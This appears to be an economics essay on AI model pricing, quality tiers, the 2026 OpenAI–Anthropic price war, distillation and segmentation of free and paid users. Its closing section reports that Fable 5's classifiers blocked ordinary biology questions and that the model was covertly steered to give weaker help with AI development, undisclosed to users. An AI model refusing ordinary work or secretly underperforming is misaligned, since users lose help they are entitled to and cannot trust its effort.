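A follower that improves its model from 5.71 to 9 loses more than half of its profit, even though the improvement was free and every buyer prefers the new model to the old one. The leader loses more than two thirds of its profit. Buyers gain a great deal because both models become cheaper and more people can afford one.

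### Why a follower may stay behind

Choi and Shin (1992) proved in *A Comment on a Model of Vertical Product Differentiation* that when some buyers end up buying nothing, the follower maximizes its profit by offering four sevenths of the leader's quality at two sevenths of the leader's price. The follower chooses this quality even though a higher one would cost it nothing to provide.

The leader always has an incentive to improve. If it improves from 10 to 12 while the follower stays at 5, the leader's profit rises from 1.63 to 2.18, and the follower's rises from 0.20 to 0.23. Shaked and Sutton also proved, for their own version of the theory, that both firms earn more as the better product improves, because a wider gap weakens price competition. In this theory, price competition therefore holds back the second-best model but not the best one.

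Wauthy showed that the follower's best quality is four sevenths of the leader's only if the keenest buyer values quality more than about 8.66 times as much as the least keen. When buyers are more alike than that, his formulas give a best quality for the follower anywhere from nearly zero to about 64 percent of the leader's. If the keenest buyer values quality less than twice as much as the least keen, the leader takes the whole market. The follower never chooses to match the leader's quality, and the leader's profit always rises with its own quality.

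A follower could also try to overtake the leader, but it gains only if it makes a large enough jump. In the example, the follower earns 0.21 at its preferred quality of 5.71, and its profit shrinks to zero as it approaches the leader's quality of 10. Beyond 10 it starts earning again, but if the old leader doesn't change its quality, the follower has to reach about 10.5 to earn more than it did at 5.71. At 12 it would earn 0.80, nearly four times what it earned at 5.71.

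*Vertical differentiation, product innovation, and dynamic competition* extends the theory to rivals that can innovate repeatedly, using Intel and AMD's competition in computer processors as its motivating example. Here too, the trailing firm never innovates just to narrow the gap. In some outcomes, it overtakes the leader. In others, one firm stops innovating, and it can earn more over time than the firm with the better product. Both firms may also keep innovating. If both succeed, the gap between them doesn't change, and each has paid for its research.

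The coasting outcome is a very clear argument that competition can lead a firm to stop advancing, but it applies to only one firm in a pair, and only when the other firm is ahead.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

These results hold only when there are exactly two firms. With three or more, Shaked and Sutton found that every firm earns nothing and at least two choose the highest quality available. They assumed that the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest. With incomes that close, only the best two products can sell, so a firm that chooses a lower quality risks being third and selling nothing. Shaked and Sutton concluded that only two firms would enter such a market if entering cost anything.

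AI has far more than two developers, and its buyers differ much more than the theory assumes, from people asking for recipes to companies automating their software work. Because their tastes vary so much, more than two products can survive. It's hard to tell from theory alone whether competition among many developers pushes them all to raise quality or lets each find a niche at its own level. The evidence on open-weight developers favours the first possibility. They are the natural followers, and they cut their distance from the frontier by about half between early 2024 and spring 2026, which a follower that wanted to keep its distance wouldn't have done. This evidence can't test the four-sevenths figure itself, because quality in the theory means what people will pay for, which is different from a benchmark score. Developers that give their weights away may also have aims other than earning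 as much as possible from selling tokens.

These results depend on the assumption that both models cost nothing to run. If the better model in the example instead costs 3 per buyer to run and the weaker one still costs nothing, the prices become 4.57 and 1.14, and the weaker model's seller earns 0.52 while the leader earns 0.49. Large models usually cost more to run than small ones released at the same time, so second place may be more profitable than the zero-cost version suggests, and the leader's reward for extra quality may be smaller. However, a newer model is sometimes both better and cheaper to run than an older one.

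Buyers of AI disagree about which model is better. Two models can have the same overall score while one writes better code and the other better prose. A firm that catches up with the leader keeps the customers who prefer its model, and neither firm has to cut its price to cost, so catching up is much less dangerous to profits.

Finally, each buyer in the theory buys one unit or none, whereas AI customers can use more when the price drops. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities had found that falling token prices were increasing use and that total AI spending was rising. If so, a price war costs sellers less than the table implies, though spending could also be rising because models are getting better.

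Despite all of this, sellers still seem likely to earn less when their models become more alike. The follower's reluctance to improve is less likely to hold.

### When better quality costs money

In the theory so far, quality is free up to some limit. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, studied firms that have to pay for it. Two firms, such as rival makers of legal assistants, build products on the same AI provider's model. Each improves its product by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the firm's own data, and the cost rises with the square of the amount. Demand for firm i's product is

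dᵢ = 1 − pᵢ − a(pᵢ − pⱼ) + qᵢ + b(qᵢ − qⱼ)

where p is price, q is quality, and j is the other firm. The number a measures how strongly customers respond to a price difference between the two firms, and b how strongly they respond to a quality difference.

If the provider's fees stay fixed, both firms spend less on quality when customers respond more to price differences (a higher a). The firms have to cut their prices, so each additional customer brings in less money, and improving the product to attract customers becomes less worthwhile. When b is higher, the firms fine-tune more and charge more, because people will pay for the better product.

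Invented numbers in the paper's formula illustrate the size of these effects. Base quality is 1, the provider charges a fee of 1 for each use of its model and no separate fee for fine-tuning, and fine-tuning costs 2 times the square of its amount. If a and b are both 1, each firm adds 0.18 to its quality. Doubling only a reduces that to 0.13, and doubling only b raises it to 0.29. Doubling both raises it from 0.18 to 0.20.

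The last case may be the most relevant to AI models, because anything that makes switching easier, such as OpenRouter, makes customers respond more strongly to both price and quality. Easier switching therefore doesn't necessarily reduce investment in quality, although a stronger response to price alone would.

Qian and colleagues then let the provider adjust its fine-tuning fee. When customers fine-tune less, the provider loses revenue and lowers the fee, which offsets some or all of the fall in quality. They found that when computing and data preparation are cheap enough, the lower fee offsets too little, and the fall in quality leaves consumers worse off despite the lower prices.

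OpenAI and Anthropic don't fine-tune a common supplier's model, so neither can count on that kind of relief. The effect at fixed fees is therefore the better guide to their rivalry. The comparison is still loose, because the two firms in the theory are identical and end up with identical products, while an AI company hopes to train a model that its rivals can't match for months.

### The price war of 2026

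Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices quickly enough to give these ideas a rough test. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) compiles a timeline from the companies' announcements. The table gives the main steps, with prices in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is text the model has already processed.

| Date | Change | Input | Output | Cached input |
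|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, down from $1 and $6 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, down from $5 and $30 for three months | 4 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 released | 10 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra released | 10 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 released (Opus 5 cost $5 and $25) | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol released | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
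| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna released | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol released | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |

Only the July and August entries are pure price competition, meaning a lower price for a model already on sale. OpenAI presented the 80 percent cut to Luna with a chart of quality against cost per task. Woolf pointed out that at the old price, Luna would have lost that comparison to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. He thought it reasonable to assume that OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to each other, but he thought a cut as large as 80 percent needed further explanation. Part of his explanation was that people can try a new model by changing a setting in their coding software, and that there are now plenty of adequate substitutes. This is close to the situation Bertrand described, and prices moved as he would have expected. Mills noted that xAI released Grok 4.7 on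 21 September with price for performance as its selling point, and lost much of that advantage within 24 hours.

At the top of the market, the price of a given level of capability fell sharply as companies released cheaper models. The flagships' list prices do not show this, so the theory seems at first to fit less well there. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were similar in capability and came out within two days of each other at the same $10 and $50. Bertrand's theory predicts that the sellers would then undercut each other. Anthropic did charge a quarter of what OpenAI did for cached input, but Woolf recorded no later cut to either model's main prices. Instead, within four weeks, each company was selling a model nearly as good for much less. Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as performing at the level of Fable 5.1, at 40 percent of its token price.

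Opus 5.5 also shows why a lower price needn't mean a worse product. Anthropic said that it takes less computing power to serve than Opus 5. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it costs around 40 percent less to run, and that OpenAI attributed its own price cuts to more efficient caching and inference (running a trained model). Both companies said they were passing the savings on. They may have had little choice, since in Bertrand's theory buyers get any saving that both sellers make.

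Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the finance software company Ramp, described the same events to Fortune as a price war that was reducing both companies' ability to profit from AI. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the price cuts came from lower costs and how much from lower margins, which affects whether they can pay for the next round of research. Either way, customers got models that cost less than the ones they replaced and scored at least as well. Woolf, who uses the new models for programming, saw no sign that the companies had sacrificed quality to lower prices.

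### The week of GPT-6 Sol

One release in that period does look like a company offering a lower price where customers had hoped for a better model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September at half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with the June price, it was 60 percent cheaper for input and 67 percent cheaper for output. It scored about one point more than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index, and Woolf called it a dud. Seven days later, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored four points more at the same list price, apart from cheaper cached input.

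The scores and costs in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). The cost is for an average task in the index, with each GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 model set to its highest reasoning level.

| Model | Index points above GPT-5.6 Sol | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | $3.26 |

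GPT-6 Sol did the same work as its predecessor, GPT-5.6, very slightly better and for 47 percent less per task. According to demand estimates from OpenRouter, halving a model's price multiplies its share by between 1.6 and 4, so one would expect GPT-6 Sol to do well. People were probably disappointed because the name GPT-6 led them to expect a larger improvement in capability. Opus 5.5, a stronger model at twice the token price, also came out the same day.

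OpenAI had probably done most of the work on GPT-6.1 Sol before anyone complained about GPT-6 Sol, because a week is very little time to train, test and release a model. The quick replacement therefore doesn't show that competition punished a weak model. The criticism may have hurried the release, but there's no way to tell from outside. The episode does show that OpenAI had a better model available and chose to sell it straight away, without charging more for it. A seller trying to protect its flagship might have held the new model back, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertised nearly the intelligence of Astra at a fifth of Astra's price.

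The list price also understates how much cheaper the new version was. GPT-6.1 Sol produced 10 to 30 percent more output than GPT-6 Sol at the same price per output token, yet cost 31 percent less per task, so the saving must have come from input. OpenAI had halved the price of cached input, which an agent uses heavily if it rereads its earlier work at every step. The new version may also have needed less input to finish a task.

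More spending didn't always buy better results, either. On a separate index of coding agents, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points higher at its second-highest effort setting than at its highest. At the second-highest setting, it beat Astra by one point for less than 15 percent of the cost.

ChatGPT Plus subscribers still had GPT-6 Sol in October, while developers who pay by the token could use the stronger version from the day it came out.

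### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that this was four times the pace at which DNA sequencing got cheaper and 18 times the pace for lithium batteries.

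The main example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75 percent at about 30 cents a question. GPT-5.6 Luna later matched that score at 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the drop at about 725-fold in under 18 months, which is far faster than 13-fold a year. The price war probably explains some of the drop, because the interval of just under 18 months fits the date of Luna's 80 percent price cut better than its release a month earlier. If the calculation uses the reduced price, the cut accounts for a factor of 5 and everything before it for a factor of about 145.

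Price wars alone can't explain the longer trend. A 13-fold fall each year compounds to about 2,200-fold over three years. Even if sellers had started out charging ten times what the models cost to run, eliminating that margin would have lowered prices only tenfold, and only once. Nearly all the rest has to come from cheaper computing and from models that need less computing to reach the same score. Competition gives firms a reason to look for those savings and pass them on.

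TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) pointed out that Epoch's figure describes the price for someone who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, not the average price people pay for AI. Many buyers don't switch this way. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price buyers pay per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens.

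At any given time, cheaper models are usually weaker. OpenAI's price list at the end of September ran from $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna to $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $10 for Astra, and capability rose with price. But because the price of a given level of capability falls 13-fold a year, a cheaper model mostly matches an earlier, more expensive one. Paying a fifth as much per question buys about what the full price bought seven or eight months before, and paying a tenth as much buys about what it bought eleven months before.

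By the same arithmetic, a company that cut its spending per question by 90 percent over a year could still have finished with a slightly better model, provided it kept switching to the cheapest model that met its needs. Its model would have got worse only if it had cut spending by more than a factor of 13, or if it had stayed with a seller that reduced quality faster than costs were falling. This applies to the kinds of problem Epoch measured, which have definite answers that a computer can check. Epoch's benchmarks don't include long legal drafting or advice to patients, and the price of doing those well may be falling more slowly.

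## Why firms sell weaker models beside stronger ones

Rivalry between companies can explain why one firm's best model is weaker than another's, but not why a firm with a strong model also makes weaker ones. A weaker model may cost less to run, and it may also let the firm charge more for the strong one. Competition tends to keep models that are weak but cheap to run, and to drive out models that a firm has weakened only to protect a higher price.

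### How a worse product can raise profits

A firm would like to charge each customer as much as that customer is willing to pay. It usually doesn't know how much that is, but it can offer products of different quality and let customers sort themselves. In *Monopoly and Product Quality*, Mussa and Rosen (1978) worked out how a monopolist would do this. The buyers who value quality most get all the quality that is worth its cost to them. Other buyers get less than would be worth its cost to them, because if the cheaper product were better, the buyers who value quality most would switch to it.

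In that theory, lower quality saves the firm money. Deneckere and McAfee (1996) showed in *Damaged Goods* that making a product worse can be profitable even when it saves nothing. A damaged good is a weaker version that costs the firm at least as much to supply as the full one. Intel's 486SX processor, for example, was a 486DX with its maths unit disabled. IBM's LaserPrinter E was an ordinary LaserPrinter with added instructions that made it pause, so that it printed five pages a minute instead of ten.

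Suppose an AI company has 300 potential customers, and running its models costs nothing. The table gives the most that each customer would pay.

| Customers | Full model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 professionals | 100 | 40 |
| 200 casual users | 30 | 25 |

If the company sells only the full model, it can charge 100 and earn 10,000 from the professionals, or charge 30 and earn 9,000 from everybody. It charges 100, and the casual users get nothing. Adding the weak model at 25 brings in 5,000 from the casual users. But the weak model is worth 15 more than its price to a professional, so the company has to cut the full model's price to 85 to keep professionals from switching. It then earns 8,500 from them, or 13,500 in total. Each professional saves 15, and the casual users get a model at the highest price they are willing to pay, so no buyer is worse off.

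The same arithmetic shows what to leave out of the weak model. Suppose a feature is worth *a* to each casual user and *b* to each professional. Adding it to the weak model lets the company charge casual users *a* more. The price it can charge professionals for the full model changes by *a* − *b*, because their cheaper alternative now costs *a* more but is worth *b* more to them. Revenue changes by 300*a* − 100*b*, so the company leaves out any feature that professionals value more than three times as much as casual users do, even if including it would cost nothing.

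In *Information Rules* (1998), Shapiro and Varian similarly advised businesses to design the best version first and then remove features, and to offer three versions if there is no obvious number. OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are both families of three, although each firm has since added a stronger model (Astra and Fable, respectively).

Users benefit in this way only if the casual users had no model before. Suppose instead that they would pay 40 for the full model. A company selling only that model would charge 40 and earn 12,000. Adding the weak model would still raise its revenue to 13,500, but the professionals would then pay 85 instead of 40, and 200 people would move from the full model to the weak one. A company can therefore profit by moving most of its users to a worse model, even if that model is no cheaper to provide.

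### What happens when a rival sells the full model

If a rival offers an equally good full model at 24 in the original example, a casual user comes out 6 ahead by buying it but only breaks even on the weak model at 25. The company would have to cut the weak model's price to 19 to keep these users. Matching the rival's price for the full model would be better, because it brings in 5 more per user and costs nothing extra. The weak model then stops selling, and professionals no longer pay 85 for the full model.

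The result changes if the weak model is cheaper to run. Suppose the full model costs 8 per user, the weak one costs 1, and competition has pushed both prices down to cost. After paying, casual users gain 24 from the weak model and 22 from the full one, so they choose the weak one. Professionals gain 92 from the full model and only 39 from the weak one, so they choose the full one. Both models sell, though no company has any power to raise prices. The weak model sells because it costs 7 less to run, while casual users would pay only 5 more for the extra quality.

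This test works only when competition is fierce. If customers are attached to one app, or the rival's model is clearly worse, a company can still sell a damaged good to the customers it would keep anyway.

### Small models cost less to run

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each weight it uses to produce a token, and the chips must also fetch those weights from memory. A model that uses a tenth as many weights therefore needs roughly a tenth of the computing per token, whereas the 486SX offered no comparable saving.

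Prices within a model family differ by about as much as one would expect if this were the main reason. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) recorded these prices in May 2026, in dollars per million input and output tokens.

| Developer | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 2.50 and 15 | GPT-5.4-mini: 0.75 and 4.50 | GPT-5.4-nano: 0.20 and 1.25 |
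| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2 and 12 | Gemini 3 Flash: 0.50 and 3 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 0.25 and 1.50 |

A twelvefold price gap could still come from a higher markup on the large model. Prices for open-weight models are better evidence of cost, because most companies that host them have no flagship of their own to protect. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) reports typical prices of around $0.10 per million tokens for models with between half a billion and eight billion weights. DeepSeek 3.2, which has more than 600 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them for each token, cost $0.30 per million tokens for input and $0.45 for output in May. Small models are therefore cheaper even when sellers gain nothing by making them look cheaper.

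The cheap end of the market is also crowded. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens, beside specialised models from Microsoft, Perplexity and others at $0.02 to $0.24. A firm whose small model cost as much to run as its flagship would struggle to compete at these prices. In August 2026, OpenAI also gave free users unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna, subject only to what it called "abuse guardrails" (quoted in Help Net Security, *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users*, 2026). It would be very unlikely to do that with a model that was expensive to run.

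Companies often make small models by distillation, which means training a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The student learns from the teacher's answers, and sometimes from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible answer, which carry more information than the answer alone. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its large reasoning model. One with 32 billion weights scored 73 percent on a hard mathematics contest, compared with 80 percent for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without a teacher, scored 47 percent.

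Distillation takes extra work to produce something weaker, as disabling the 486's maths unit did, but it saves money on every answer the weaker model gives. It also gives a firm a reason to keep improving its best model even if most customers never use it, since distilling a better model produces a better cheap one.

The GPT-6 Sol that ChatGPT Plus subscribers still had in October 2026 looks closer to a damaged good. If GPT-6.1 Sol, which was cheaper for developers to use, was also cheaper for OpenAI to run, keeping subscribers on the weaker model saved OpenAI nothing. But OpenAI may have needed time to tune the newer model for chat, as it had done with GPT-5.6 Sol.

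### The most profitable menu

An AI company can vary what it sells by offering models of different sizes and by limiting how much computing each customer gets. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) examines what a monopolist with a single base model should offer. In its theory, quality depends on the tokens a buyer puts in, the tokens the model produces, and any fine-tuning on the buyer's own data.

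Buyers have many tasks, and the seller can't see which tasks they use the model for. But if extra tokens bring diminishing returns in the same pattern on every task, a single number θ captures how much a buyer values good answers overall. The seller then gives each buyer the quality Q at which

θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ) = C′(Q)

where C′(Q) is the cost of a little more quality, F(θ) is the share of buyers with an index below θ, and f(θ) is how densely buyers cluster around θ. Without the subtracted term, each buyer would get all the quality that is worth its cost. The term measures what the seller loses on keener buyers when it improves a cheaper product.

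The version for two groups of buyers applies to the earlier example. There are half as many professionals as casual users, so for each casual user who gets it, the full model is worth 30 − 0.5 × (100 − 30) = −5 to the company, and the weak model is worth 25 − 0.5 × (40 − 25) = 17.5.

The paper also has a numerical example, in which most buyers have fairly low indexes. Its formulas give these qualities:

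| Buyer's index θ | Quality worth its cost | Quality the monopolist sells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Only the most eager buyer gets the right amount, and the five ninths of potential buyers with an index below one third get nothing. That last result doesn't fit ChatGPT, which serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing. The theory assumes a monopolist earns money only from what buyers pay, but free users can also bring in revenue by seeing advertisements or subscribing later.

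The seller can offer this menu by charging an upfront fee plus a price per token. In the numerical example, the buyer at 0.5 pays a fee of 0.08 and twice the seller's cost per token, while the buyer at 1 pays a fee of 0.71 and only the seller's cost per token. Real subscriptions look similar. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's plans from $20 to $200 a month offer the same family of models with different allowances, while OpenAI's more expensive plans add larger allowances and stronger models.

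This resemblance is weak evidence that segmentation drives the plans, because a firm pricing at cost would also charge more for larger allowances. The flat token prices developers pay are just as ambiguous. Toulouse School of Economics takes them as a sign that companies are putting growth ahead of profit. But the per-task prices that McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) derive for a profit-maximising monopolist in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* don't depend on volume either.

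Competition changes most what the leading firm offers buyers in the middle of the market. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, a retitled revision of Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's paper, adds open-weight rivals that sell at cost. Slides by Bergemann and colleagues divide the buyers into up to three groups. Buyers with low indexes use only the open-weight model, and those with high indexes get what the leading firm would have sold them anyway. The leader sells those in between just enough quality that they don't want any open-weight tokens, which is more than it would have sold them without the competition. The threat of losing these buyers therefore reverses some of the reduction in quality, as the rival at 24 did in the simpler example.

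### Who chooses how long a model thinks

A firm can sell several levels of quality from the same weights by varying reasoning effort. Low effort saves computing, so it isn't a damaged good in the strict sense. But the seller's incentive depends on how it charges. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so each extra token costs the seller money, while developers pay per token, so longer answers bring in more revenue.

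Artola Velasco and colleagues studied sellers that charge by the token and choose the effort themselves. In their opening example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents, and sellers charge 25 percent more than their costs. The first seller has two settings:

| Effort | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's gain after paying | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
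| High | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |

The second seller's best offer leaves the user only 38 cents ahead. The first seller would win the customer with either low or high effort, so it chooses high effort, which quadruples its profit but leaves the user much worse off than low effort would. In general, the seller with the best offer raises effort as far as it can without losing the customer.

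If the second seller improved its offer to 60 cents, the first would have to switch to low effort. Competition would then lower accuracy from 90 to 70 percent but leave the user better off.

The study also simulated markets in which real open-weight models answered school mathematics problems. In one market, nine sellers offered models that could write several answers and submit the best one. These sellers settled on 16 attempts for the typical question, although two would have given the best balance of quality and cost. That wasted about 16 percent of the total benefit to users and sellers. In another market, three sellers of distilled reasoning models wasted about 0.6 percent. The simulations assume that every seller has the same 25 percent margin and that users can't change how much effort a model puts into an answer.

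The default may matter less when users can change it. In *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026) analysed a seller that sets a token price and a default amount of reasoning, which each user can accept, change or refuse. The default affects how much reasoning users get only if they value the convenience of leaving it alone. Otherwise, they end up with the amount that suits them best. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT users largely ignored the menu for switching models, which suggests that they do value that convenience.

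Firms can also substitute a smaller model at higher effort for a larger one at lower effort. In autumn 2026, OpenAI told some Plus and Pro subscribers that a default setting in ChatGPT's work product might give them GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of the larger GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Their answers could get better or worse, depending on the task.

Firms may also sell slower AI services beside faster ones. McDougall and Sankaralingam show that a slow service can be cheaper to run, unlike the textbook damaged good, which the seller deliberately slows down. A chip that processes many requests together costs less per request but takes longer to finish each one. They calculate that offering both a fast and a slow service earns 26 to 66 percent more profit than the best single service when hardware costs are large relative to the value of a request. When faster hardware costs only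 a little more, one service is enough.

### The rise and fall of the GPT-5 router

For four months after OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, software determined how good an answer free users got. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. Its choice depended on the type of conversation, its difficulty, whether the answer needed tools, and whether the user had asked the model to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models themselves. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of both models answered their questions.

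This arrangement was more generous to free users than the old one, which had given almost none of them a reasoning model. But many regular users were angry at losing the models they were used to, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* recalls complaints that the new chatbot seemed "lobotomized". The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" and brought back GPT-4o.

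On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically routing free users and Go subscribers between models. They got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected the reasoning model from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic routing. OpenAI said in its release note that the change was meant "to maximize choice". Gizmodo thought OpenAI was almost certainly counting on many people not to notice which model they were using.

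*OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) gives another reason for removing the router: it had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because users preferred fast answers to better ones. If so, the instant model wasn't simply a worse product for them. Vertical differentiation requires buyers to agree on which product is better, and here many seem to have preferred the one that scored lower on hard problems. They may also have misjudged the answers, since delays are easier to notice than subtle mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argued that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better. Cost and user preference were both reasons to remove the router, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

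The system card had already announced a plan to merge the fast and reasoning models into one. By August 2026, paid users had a slider with five levels of effort, and free users had a "Think" button on GPT-5.6 Luna. The button made the small model reason more, whereas the router had sometimes switched free users to a stronger model without their asking.

### How far behind free users are

The most direct comparison comes from OpenAI's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, which Help Net Security reported. Sol, the paid model, gave 68 percent fewer answers with a factual error than the outgoing GPT-5.5 Instant, and Luna gave 62 percent fewer. If GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in 10 percent of its answers, Luna would make them in 3.8 percent and Sol in 3.2 percent. The gap is small for such different models, but the test measured factual errors, and strong models probably have a larger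 advantage in long pieces of work.

Prices suggest a wider gap. GPT-6 Luna's tokens cost a twentieth as much as GPT-6 Sol's and a hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra's. Epoch AI estimated that prices fall 13-fold a year, and at that rate Luna is roughly 14 months behind Sol and 22 months behind Astra. These figures are rough because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task and Astra's price may include a larger markup.

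### Effects on the four measures

Segmentation probably helps advance the frontier. In the worked example it raised the company's revenue by 35 percent, which leaves more to spend on research, and customers who never buy the strong model can still benefit from weaker models distilled from it. If price is the only consideration, a firm should also keep selling its best model at full strength, because the keenest buyers pay the most for it and weakening it would give up the firm's most profitable sales. Safety concerns and rivals can still lead a firm to withhold its best model.

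Changes in the average capability of users' models are harder to interpret. Suppose the full model in the worked example scores 100 on some index and the weak one scores 60. When only the 100 professionals can afford the full model, the average score across users is 100. Adding the weak model brings in 200 casual users and lowers the average to (100 × 100 + 200 × 60)/300, or about 73, although nobody has moved to a worse model. In the variant where casual users would pay 40 for the full model, the average also falls from 100 to 73, but because 200 people have moved from the full model to the weak one. Telling whether segmentation has made AI worse for ordinary people therefore requires knowing what users of the weak model had before.

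A firm can lower the quality some customers get by switching their plan to a weaker model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Go subscribers would get up to three hours a day of voice chat with GPT-Live-1 mini instead of GPT-Live-1. Plus subscribers kept up to three hours a day with the full version, and subscribers on the $200 plan got unlimited use of it. Voice chat probably got worse for Go subscribers, though neither model had changed.

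## Why firms limit or withhold models they could sell

Firms also hold back capability for reasons that have little to do with price. A company may worry that someone will use a strong model to do harm, or that a rival will use it to catch up. Sometimes a model fails the company's own safety tests, or the government forbids its sale. A company may also wait because an improvement is too small to be worth releasing. The clearest case of holding back capability is Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, because Anthropic sold the public a restricted version of a model and also published test scores for the unrestricted version.

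### One model in two forms

Two months earlier, Anthropic had given an early model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of cybersecurity teams and companies that maintain important software. They used it to find and repair weaknesses, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic didn't sell the model to the public because criminals could have used the same skill to break into systems.

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5. Everyone else could buy Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but comes with extra classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic's own apps notified users when a blocked request about hacking, biology or chemistry had gone to Opus 4.8. API developers got a refusal with a reason,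 unless they had turned on this fallback themselves. Anthropic reported in its launch post that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

One of Anthropic's tests suggests that a model can stand in for rare expertise. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Two of the other three produced better plans than every specialist team, and the graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of about 73 working days without AI. Six teams is a very small sample, but if the result holds, a model may also help people without that expertise cause an outbreak.

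The classifiers blocked far more than Anthropic thought dangerous, because broad ones were quicker to build. Fable 5 launched in June with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. A company without rivals might have found it easier to wait. An update in August reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, though questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them.

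Fable 5 resembles a damaged good, since it has the same weights as Mythos 5 and its classifiers add to the cost of running it. But Anthropic charged the same for both, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A company that had weakened a model to charge keen buyers more would have priced the full version higher.

### The limit that users couldn't see

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with building large AI models, at first without telling users (original system card passage, quoted in Willison 2026). Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with work such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models, but less effectively. Anthropic's methods included altering the prompt, steering the model (shifting the numbers inside it as it worked) and adding a small amount of training. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of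 traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The launch post listed the other classifiers but didn't mention this restriction.

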